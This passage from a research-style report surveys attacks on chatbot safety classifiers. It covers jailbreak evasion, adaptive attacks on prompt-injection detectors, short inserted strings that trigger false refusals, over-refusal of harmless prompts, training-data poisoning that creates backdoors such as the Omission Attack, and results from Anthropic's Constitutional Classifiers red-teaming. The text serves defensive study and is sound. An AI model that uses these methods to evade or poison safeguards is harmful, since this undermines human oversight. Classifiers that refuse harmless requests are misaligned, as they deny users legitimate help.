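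In Fomin's tests, detection also depended heavily on the type of attack. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. That may be why LlamaGuard-3-8B did so badly in Young's test, where about three quarters of the harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections.

Given these two studies, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a guard model will catch unfamiliar attacks, whether or not the prompts leaked. Either way, a company choosing a guard model should test it on material from a source that its developers haven't used.

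### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Young and Fomin both tested fixed prompts. An attacker who fails can change the prompt and try again, so a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection. If a classifier misses 1% of altered inputs and attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Attackers who learn from their failures would need fewer attempts.

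Another weakness of fixed collections is that they consist largely of attacks that worked on earlier models, which anyone building a defence can study or train on. A good result then shows that the defence handles known attacks, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried to evade six detection systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and in some cases succeeded 100% of the time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a set of input and output classifiers that reduced the success rate of earlier attacks on catastrophic-misuse requests to 0%. They then used an attack designed for layered defences, which got past the classifiers 71% of the time.

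Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were separate classifiers, and others changed the chatbot's instructions or training. For each defence, the team chose an attack method that seemed likely to work and let it improve through repeated attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

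Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for the chatbot. They were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party uses text to try to redirect the chatbot. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

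The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an ordinary user usually lacks. The automated search had access to each detector's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A consumer chatbot typically shows no scores, and the company can suspend an account after repeated attempts. A 90% success rate in these experiments therefore does not measure an ordinary user's chance of getting past a classifier.

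Fixed tests are useful for measuring performance against known attacks and comparing versions of the same classifier, but they can't support a claim of robustness. An adaptive test can show that a defence fails against an attacker with a given level of access, and suggest how much effort that takes. If the attack fails, a better one may still exist. Nasr and colleagues add that the automated judges often used to score these experiments can also be fooled, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

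### Setting off false alarms

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied attacks that insert a short piece of text into another person's requests so that the safeguard wrongly rejects them. The attacker does not control the chatbot company's servers. In the main scenario, the victim's software adds a stored template to every request, and the attacker either alters that template through a software flaw or tricks the victim into installing a malicious one.

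The inserted text has to work on requests that the attacker has never seen. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search that started from an openly harmful text and repeatedly changed and shortened it, keeping versions that still triggered the classifier on a range of harmless requests. The resulting texts were often about 30 to 50 characters long and had little obvious meaning. The team measured success as the share of harmless requests that the classifier rejected when the text was inserted.

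| Attacker's access | Target | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | Llama Guard 3 | 82–99% |
| Queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| Queries only | GPT-3.5 | 16–53% |
| Queries only | GPT-4o | 12–16% |
| None, text made for Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 66% |
| None, text made for Llama Guard 3 | Original Llama Guard | 28% |
| None, text made for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

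The ranges cover different positions for the inserted text and, in tests with full access, different limits on its vocabulary. The attack works because a few strongly incriminating fragments can outweigh the harmless text around them. It was more effective on short requests, which contain less harmless text.

Attackers also have more freedom in false-triggering than in evasion, because the text they insert only has to go unnoticed and doesn't have to mean anything.

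Ordinary false positive rates are a poor guide to this risk, as results for Llama Guard 3 show. In Young's test, the 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of harmless prompts and missed most of the harmful ones, so it looked far too permissive. Yet Zhang and colleagues could make the same model reject nearly every harmless request. Their attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often against it than against the original Llama Guard.

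The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o measure refusals by the chatbot itself, so they are not directly comparable with results for separate classifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because of its reasoning ability, but this remains a hypothesis.

Consumer chatbots usually give an attacker no template to edit, so an attack is more likely to come through a web page or shared file. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent adds a file's contents to its input. But they measured their success rates with text placed inside the request, so the rates may not hold for a classifier that treats files separately. Deleting the text ends the attack, but a victim who sees only a refusal has little reason to suspect a file.

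Zhang and colleagues also caused false alarms by corrupting a model's training data, which makes those experiments a form of poisoning.

### Over-refusal on harmless prompts

Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless prompts that no attacker has altered, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, asking how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless, but the word "kill" often appears in violent requests.

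The choice of harmless prompts can greatly change the result. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some detectors, including PromptGuard, correctly passed only 5% to 35% of deliberately confusing harmless prompts. Fomin found that PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged just 0.4% of the harmless material in his collection. The difference may partly reflect the version, but deliberately confusing prompts are also much harder to classify than ordinary questions and emails.

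High recall can be misleading without the false-positive rate. Fomin tested a detector from Deepset that caught 99.8% of the attacks in his collection but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Protect AI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but caught none of the direct harmful requests and 8% of the indirect prompt injections. Both are specialised prompt-injection detectors, so Protect AI's may not have been built to catch direct harmful requests.

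The same trade-off appeared when Fomin used a general language model as the classifier and changed only its instructions. One version caught 11% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 1.4%. Another caught 93%, but its false positive rate was 18.9% overall and 91.1% on one set of harmless emails.

Over-refusal benchmarks have the same limitation as fixed evasion tests. They estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes on a chosen set of harmless prompts, but an attacker will look for the input it handles worst. A company worried about false-triggering would also have to run a search like Zhang and colleagues' search.

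### Defences and what they cost

Input normalisation converts altered text back into a standard form before the classifier scores it. Hosseini and colleagues suggested spell checking for Perspective. They thought it would expose many of their changes but warned that it might also cause more false alarms, and they didn't measure either effect. A false alarm could occur if a harmless name or slang term were "corrected" into an abusive word. Normalisation also doesn't help with Young's harder prompts, which were difficult because of their meaning, not their spelling.

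A related defence randomly changes the input before scoring it, to try to break an optimised attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence, and another that adds protective text to the input, against attacks that falsely trigger the classifier. They reported that the defences could reduce the attack's success rate to about 40%, but also reduced recall on ordinary harmful prompts to below 30% and raised the false positive rate above 10%.

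That drop in performance would make the classifier almost useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 100 of them risky, a classifier with 30% recall and a 10% false positive rate would produce 30 correct flags and 90 false ones. Its precision would be 25%, compared with 64% for the undefended classifier.

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that a developer could include every variant of every word, and later work supports that doubt. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train a chatbot on known attacks. The reported attack success rate against one was 2%, and an adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Attacks on the other two succeeded in every case tested.

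These three defences changed the chatbot rather than a separate classifier, but a classifier trained on a fixed list of attacks faces the same problem. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, adversarial training has worked better when developers generated new attacks throughout training. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Broader training data seems to help with familiar types of attack. While developing their own detector, Neves and colleagues had to remove datasets whose licences were too restrictive, and the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.16. Training longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The researchers also added harmless prompts that resembled attacks, to keep the wider coverage from producing more false alarms.

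Some classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can read the whole exchange, which gives them context that a single message lacks. Other detectors read only short stretches of text, often 512 tokens (a few hundred words), while the chatbot reads far more. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which attacks that exploited this mismatch got past one of Meta's small detectors every time.

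A longer input takes more computation to process and can make a brief sign of risk harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that inserted text triggered fewer false alarms in longer requests. The added length might dilute a short harmful passage in the same way, which would make evasion easier. Young tested only single messages, so his results can't show whether more context would have helped the guard models.

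Ensembles combine several classifiers so that one may catch what another misses. For example, two classifiers might each miss 20% of risky messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent and the system acted whenever either flagged a message, it would miss only 4% of risky messages but wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones. If both made the same mistakes, using two classifiers would give the same results as using one.

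Related models share weaknesses. The text that Zhang and colleagues optimised for Llama Guard 3 also triggered Llama Guard 2 on 66% of harmless requests. An ensemble of similar guard models would therefore gain less than the calculation suggests. If a single flag were enough to block a request, an attacker could cause false alarms by triggering only one of the models.

Neves and colleagues averaged the scores of three small neural networks. The ensemble takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. It had an F1 score of 0.92 on their own set of 50 prompts, compared with 0.87 and 0.81 for two of its members. A few prompts could account for a difference of that size, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the test material may have resembled the training data. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, the ensemble's AUC was 0.747, and larger general-purpose language models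 did better. Several of the researchers work for the company Quickium Technology.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past every detector they evaluated, even when detectors were combined. They still recommend detectors as part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attempts.

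## Laboratory tests with poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a classifier's training can cause it to misclassify messages without disguising every one. These errors can affect every user and last until someone retrains or replaces the classifier. The attacker needs access to the training data, and the experiments differ mainly in how much access they assume.

### Spam that taught a filter to block ordinary mail

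In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a mail filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the attacker's emails were always labelled as spam in the training data. Those labels were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the attack.

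SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it, the basic score is s/(s + h). In a hypothetical example, a word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails scores about 0.09, which marks it as innocent. Adding 101 spam emails that contain the word to the training data raises its score to about 0.68. (The real filter also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value.) Most words appear in only a small share of emails, so attack emails that contain a whole dictionary can raise the scores of nearly all words in this way at once.

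Nelson and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a spam filter using 10,000 emails, half of them spam. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

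A second attack targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 spam emails containing words that email would probably include. By guessing 30% of an email's words, the attacker changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets.

This was the first clear case of poisoning used to cause false alarms in a widely used text filter. Nelson and colleagues credit the idea to Chung and Mok, who had described in 2006 how to make a worm detector generate rules that blocked legitimate network traffic.

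### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

SpamBayes learns only from mail, whereas a guard model is built on a language model already trained on a vast amount of web text, where an attacker could plant documents. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

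"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment with 72 language models trained from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally given proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

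One plausible reason is that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer adapts a model with a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

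They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. Later evidence is mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors that made AI agents run a particular command survived later training that was otherwise clean. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead planted a preference for one company over another. Later training on clean data weakened this preference, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies planted very different behaviours.

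### Why classifiers need their own tests

The near-constant number was found in models that write text, and it doesn't hold for every classifier. In SpamBayes, a word's score depends on shares of the mail, so an attacker needs more messages as the mailbox grows. If the mailbox in the earlier example were ten times larger, with the same proportions, 101 attack emails would raise the word's score from 0.09 to only 0.23.

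Guard models are closer to the models that Souly and colleagues tested, but the attacker's access may differ. In their tests, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer that the model should learn. Someone attacking a classifier may be able to supply only the text, while the company's own process labels it. An attacker who wants false alarms also can't rely on adding a trigger later, because other people write the messages that would be flagged.

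Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor a classifier whatever the size of the training set, although the backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust in some conditions. This suggests that a company can't protect a guard model from backdoors just by adding more clean data, but it doesn't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to cause false alarms.

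### Retraining on a few observed jailbreaks

Companies have good reason to keep retraining their classifiers, because adaptive attacks eventually get past most fixed defences. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this quickly. The company first identifies a jailbreak that has already succeeded, for instance through a slower review of the chatbot's answers. A separate language model then writes many variants that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The company retrains its classifier on these variants and on harmless messages.

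Peng and colleagues tested the method with six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots, each with Llama Guard 2 as its input classifier. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks that used a modified strategy succeeded 93.6% less often. Peng and colleagues adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same, and refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

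Much of the reduction in attack success came from the synthetic variants. When the team only repeated the observed jailbreak in the training data, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants of each strategy, it fell to about 1.3%.

The researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, so the attacks were not adapted to the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. They also considered the method inadequate on its own where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because the company learns about a jailbreak only after it has worked.

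### How 18 jailbreaks become 1% of the training data

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of attack that Peng and colleagues had warned about. They report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards, but they tested their attack on a laboratory copy of the process, not on a live service.

The attacker can submit jailbreaks and alter their content. A submission must still look harmful and keep its original goal, or the company won't use it. The attacker can't alter the harmless training examples or change any labels, so they can influence only examples that the company labels unsafe.

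This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the company labels as unsafe everything that its generating model writes from a jailbreak. If the attacker can make that model write something harmless, the text enters the training data with the wrong label, without anyone tampering with the label.

The training set contained 6,000 examples. Half were harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the other half came from three jailbreak methods. For each method, the team had 300 original jailbreaks, called references, from which the generating model wrote 1,000 variants, an average of 3.33 per reference. If an attacker poisons 18 references, those references produce about 60 training examples, or 1% of the training set.

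The attacker's 18 references made up 2% of all 900 and 6% of those for one jailbreak method. The 1% figure is an upper estimate of the poison that reached the classifier, because the generating model did not always produce what the attacker wanted. The paper's impact statement refers to a single input expanding into "hundreds of poisoned training examples", but in this experiment each reference produced only three or four.

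The team retrained Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, on these examples until it correctly classified at least 90% of the validation examples for every jailbreak method. A company that checked only this measure would have considered the update successful.

### False alarms on chosen subjects

A classifier can learn a shortcut, meaning a feature that separates the labels in its training data but has little to do with risk. If harmless legal questions appear often among the unsafe examples but rarely among the safe ones, the classifier can fit the data by treating legal questions as unsafe. It will then also flag new legal questions.

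The table shows what happened when Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data to create shortcuts of this kind.

| Target of the attack | Harmless target messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23% in other formats |
| Text in JSON, HTML or YAML, three computer formats | 100% for each | 0–8% in other formats |
| Plain-text questions | 91% | 0–2% in other formats |
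| Professional law | 98% | See below |
| Econometrics | 96% | See below |
| International law | 75% | See below |
| Machine learning | 73% | See below |
| High school biology | 47% | See below |
| Messages that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of messages that mention Claude |

In the attacks on school and professional subjects, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects. Without poisoning, the retrained classifier flagged almost none of the questions in any format or subject. The format attacks also worked on a second set of questions not used in the poisoning, with false positive rates between 85% and 100%. This suggests that the classifier had learned the format rather than particular questions.

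The attacks that targeted a name show that the rest of the training data can make a classifier's shortcut more specific. In an early version, a classifier poisoned to raise false alarms about ChatGPT also raised them for 70% of messages about Claude. This happened much less when the poisoned examples closely resembled the safe ones except for the name. The name was then the only useful difference between the two groups, so the training data gave little basis for flagging messages about other chatbots.

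False alarms this narrow could be hard for a company to notice. Suppose a classifier normally flags 1% of harmless messages, and legal questions make up 0.5% of all harmless messages. If the classifier starts flagging 98% of the legal questions, almost everyone who asks about law would notice a problem, but the overall false positive rate would rise only to about 1.5%.

Broad false alarms were harder to cause. When the attacker targeted ordinary messages in general and poisoned 5% of the training data, false positive rates across four collections were 39% to 50%, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. The introduction to *Rapid Poison* claims up to 88% with only 1% poisoned, which doesn't match these results, so the size of the effect on ordinary messages is uncertain.

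All of these attacks depended on control over the generating model's output. When Huang and colleagues altered the jailbreaks without taking over that model, attacks on three chatbot names produced false positive rates of only 6% to 9.5%.

### Misses caused by what the unsafe examples leave out

Making the classifier miss a jailbreak is harder for this attacker. Attackers usually create such a backdoor by putting a trigger in examples labeled safe, so that the classifier associates the trigger with safety, but the attacker Huang and colleagues study can influence only the unsafe examples.

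In the Omission Attack, the attacker chooses a concept that appears in some harmless messages, removes it from copies of them, and gets the altered copies into the training data labeled as unsafe. The training data then contains similar messages labeled safe and unsafe, but the concept appears only in the safe ones. The classifier learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety, and the attacker can later add it to a harmful request.

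With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier missed 96% of 100 plainly harmful requests when they involved one concept, a common type of request for help with generative AI. It missed 87% when they referred to a fictional world and 73% when they used a certain writing style. Without poisoning, it missed 6% of the harmful requests with the fictional references.

Results on jailbreaks varied more. The fictional references caused the poisoned classifier to miss 55% of jailbreaks from one method, compared with none for the clean classifier. These figures may matter more than the higher ones for plain requests, because the chatbot itself would refuse many of those.

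Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned a general concept and not just a string of words. Related wording that never appeared in the training data worked about as well as the original. In the classifier's later layers, the internal activations for harmful requests that contained the concept moved towards the region occupied by harmless messages, while random text of the same length did not have this effect.

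The number of examples can't fully explain why omission is so powerful, since the fictional references appeared in no more than three of the training conversations and the writing style in eight. The researchers hypothesize that the classifier also draws on associations from its original training, where the concept mostly appeared in harmless text.

The backdoor also works without Rapid Response. When the researchers put the altered examples directly into the training data at the same 1% rate, Llama Guard 4 missed 94% to 100% of the jailbreaks and 62% to 63% of the plain harmful requests that contained the concept. The attack also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier from Meta. Any process that lets outsiders influence unsafe examples could have this weakness. Distress classifiers would have it only if outsiders can influence their examples in a similar way, which depends on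 who supplies the labels.

### Screening submissions and hardening the generator

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected every jailbreak before the generating model received it. The inspector missed 10.3% of the poisoned references and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Its miss rate rose to 24.1% for the attack on coding tasks.

At the average rate, about two of the 18 poisoned references would get through and produce six or seven training examples. To get 18 past the inspector, an attacker would have to submit about 175, which would be much harder to hide among 300. But Huang and colleagues measured only how many poisoned references the inspector caught, not how much damage the rest would do.

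Repairing a flagged reference was less successful than detecting it. In 35% of correct detections, the cleaning step deleted the entire text, and in 56% it left traces of the attack. A company could discard flagged references instead, but it would lose a few genuine jailbreaks that it might have learned from.

The second defence replaced the generating model with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. It ignored the attacker's manipulation completely, and the false positive rate for the attack on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested this defence only on that target, and not against the Omission Attack.

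They warn that both results probably overstate the protection, because their attacks were fixed and handmade. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on similar defences, including SecAlign, suggest this concern is realistic. The choice of generating model may also involve a tradeoff, since Huang and colleagues expect a specialised paraphrasing model to resist manipulation better but write less useful variants.

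A company could also check the generated examples before training on them. This should help most against false-alarm poisoning, where the supposed jailbreaks are harmless messages. But real new jailbreaks can also look harmless, which is why the classifier missed them. Huang and colleagues point out that a strict filter would remove some of the variety that makes the generated examples useful, and they did not test such a filter.

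In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and four chatbot models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The rate was 68.6% with a defence that changed the training procedure and 49.0% with one that filtered the model's output.

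This method doesn't transfer easily to classifiers because it turns harmful training text into harmless text, and a classifier needs harmful examples to learn what to flag. A company could safely rewrite only the harmless examples, which Huang and colleagues' attacker never tampers with.

### Tracing where examples came from

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from. In a system such as Rapid Response, it would link every synthetic example to its original jailbreak and to the account that submitted it. The company could then remove all the variants of a jailbreak that turned out to be poisoned. It could also limit the influence of any one account, though an attacker could get around this limit by using several accounts.

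Evidence on how poisoned data could enter a training set comes mainly from web text, not classifier data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a language model's training set. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, and later steps removed most of the planted text, leaving an overall chance of about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to plant the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated posting.

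Among comments that survived extraction from the page, ordinary quality filters removed most of the planted ones, but they removed natural ones at a similar rate. Of the planted comments, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of the natural ones. The filters mostly measured the quality of the page, whereas a record of sources could help a company decide which text to trust. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also recommends giving less weight to anonymous web text, but describes checks on the finished system as more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

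### Testing against a clean holdout set

A holdout set is a set of examples that the company keeps out of training and uses to test each new version. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defences applied after training typically need a small set of clean examples and access to the model's internals. The holdout set has to come from a source the attacker can't influence, or the attacker could poison the test as well.

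Nelson and colleagues ran an early version of this defence on SpamBayes. They trained small filters with and without each new email and compared the errors on 50 other messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

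The same test failed against the attacks on a single future email because they did little harm to the messages in the holdout set. Huang and colleagues' narrow false alarms raise a similar problem. If a holdout set of 1,000 harmless messages included five legal questions, a classifier that flagged every legal question would produce only about five extra flags, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

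A company can make the test more sensitive by including enough examples of each important subject and format and reporting a separate false positive rate for each. A false positive rate of 98% on 200 legal questions would be obvious. These changes won't reliably reveal a backdoor, because the holdout set would need to contain harmful requests with the attacker's chosen concept, which the company doesn't know.

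Adjusting a spam filter's thresholds after an attack does not replace finding the poisoned data. When Nelson and colleagues chose new thresholds using held-out mail, the filter stopped putting legitimate messages in the spam folder. But it marked almost all actual spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail.

### Rolling back a poisoned classifier

If a company discovers poisoning, it can roll back to a version of the classifier from before the attack. The reason to do so is that backdoors are hard to remove from a trained model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. Halloran and Bhatt state that there is no known effective way to remove such behaviour once a model has learned it. Neither study tested rollback, and both worked with models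 that write text.

Rolling back to an older version would also undo what the classifier has learned since, so jailbreaks that later updates had blocked could work again. With good provenance records, the company could retrain the older version on the examples it still trusts. To choose which version to restore, the company needs to know when the poisoning began. User complaints about false alarms may reveal this, but a backdoor can be present in every saved version for months before anyone uses it.

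## Evidence from production systems for abuse and misuse

Red-teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its own system, comes closer to real use than most laboratory experiments do. Long-running services such as Gmail also have records of people who attacked their classifiers for profit or spite.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the classifiers that guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps, so a single leaked answer matters less than a method that works consistently.

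The developers started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each topic, and the topic determined the label. The developers also translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks automatically. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless material from contractors.

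This process uses no user messages or complaints as training data, so the public has no obvious way to poison the classifier. The weak point is the rules, because a badly drawn rule would mislabel every example written from it, and the classifier gets no examples of dangers the rules omit.

The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier judged each answer while Claude was still writing it. In training, every partial answer carried the label of the complete one, so the classifier learned to estimate, after each token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the whole answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer when that estimate passed a threshold. Because one high score was enough to stop an answer, Sharma and colleagues gradually switched from training on the current score to training on the highest score so far, which improved performance.

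### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic ran the first large test as a bounty through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten prohibited questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model scored each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

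Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

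The prototype achieved its robustness by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any consumer product. Participants also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Some collected points with very long answers, and others reworded a question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores indicate.

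One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had caught the attack. A software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

To separate the classifiers' contribution from Claude's own, the team tested several sets of safeguards on a random tenth of the bounty requests. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction on these requests. The starting rate was probably low because participants had already changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

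### A usable version and a public demonstration

Anthropic then built a version that took less compute to run, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. This version covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

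Sharma and colleagues tested only prompts that had gotten a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the 86% is not a success rate for jailbreaks in general. They included techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, which makes the test harder than many benchmarks. But the prompts were fixed and concerned only ten questions, so the 4.4% has the same limits as other results from non-adaptive tests.

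With the classifiers, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This difference of about 19 conversations was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

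These participants got feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could have investigated accounts that were repeatedly flagged and retrained the classifiers on what it found.

### Scoring both sides of a conversation

Further testing revealed a weakness in scoring requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or get Claude to answer in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request while Claude is still writing.

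Disguise also worsens the answers the attacker gets. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49% and 32%. In Lowd and Meek's terms, this loss of competence is what the attacker gives up to evade the classifier. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, which would be bad for the defender.

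The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues added the cheap first stage of Anthropic's two-stage design. In the final system, that first stage is a linear probe on Claude's internal activations, the numbers that its neural network computes for each token. If ψ is the list of activations, the probe calculates

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

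where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training, the team averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to keep one odd word from causing a flag.

The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works well partly because the two make different mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the ensemble avoids some of the weaknesses that similar guard models share.

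Anthropic adds that Claude's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. This is plausible, but the human red-teaming tested the whole system and did not separately measure attacks on the probe.

### What attackers still achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

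| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to first system | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
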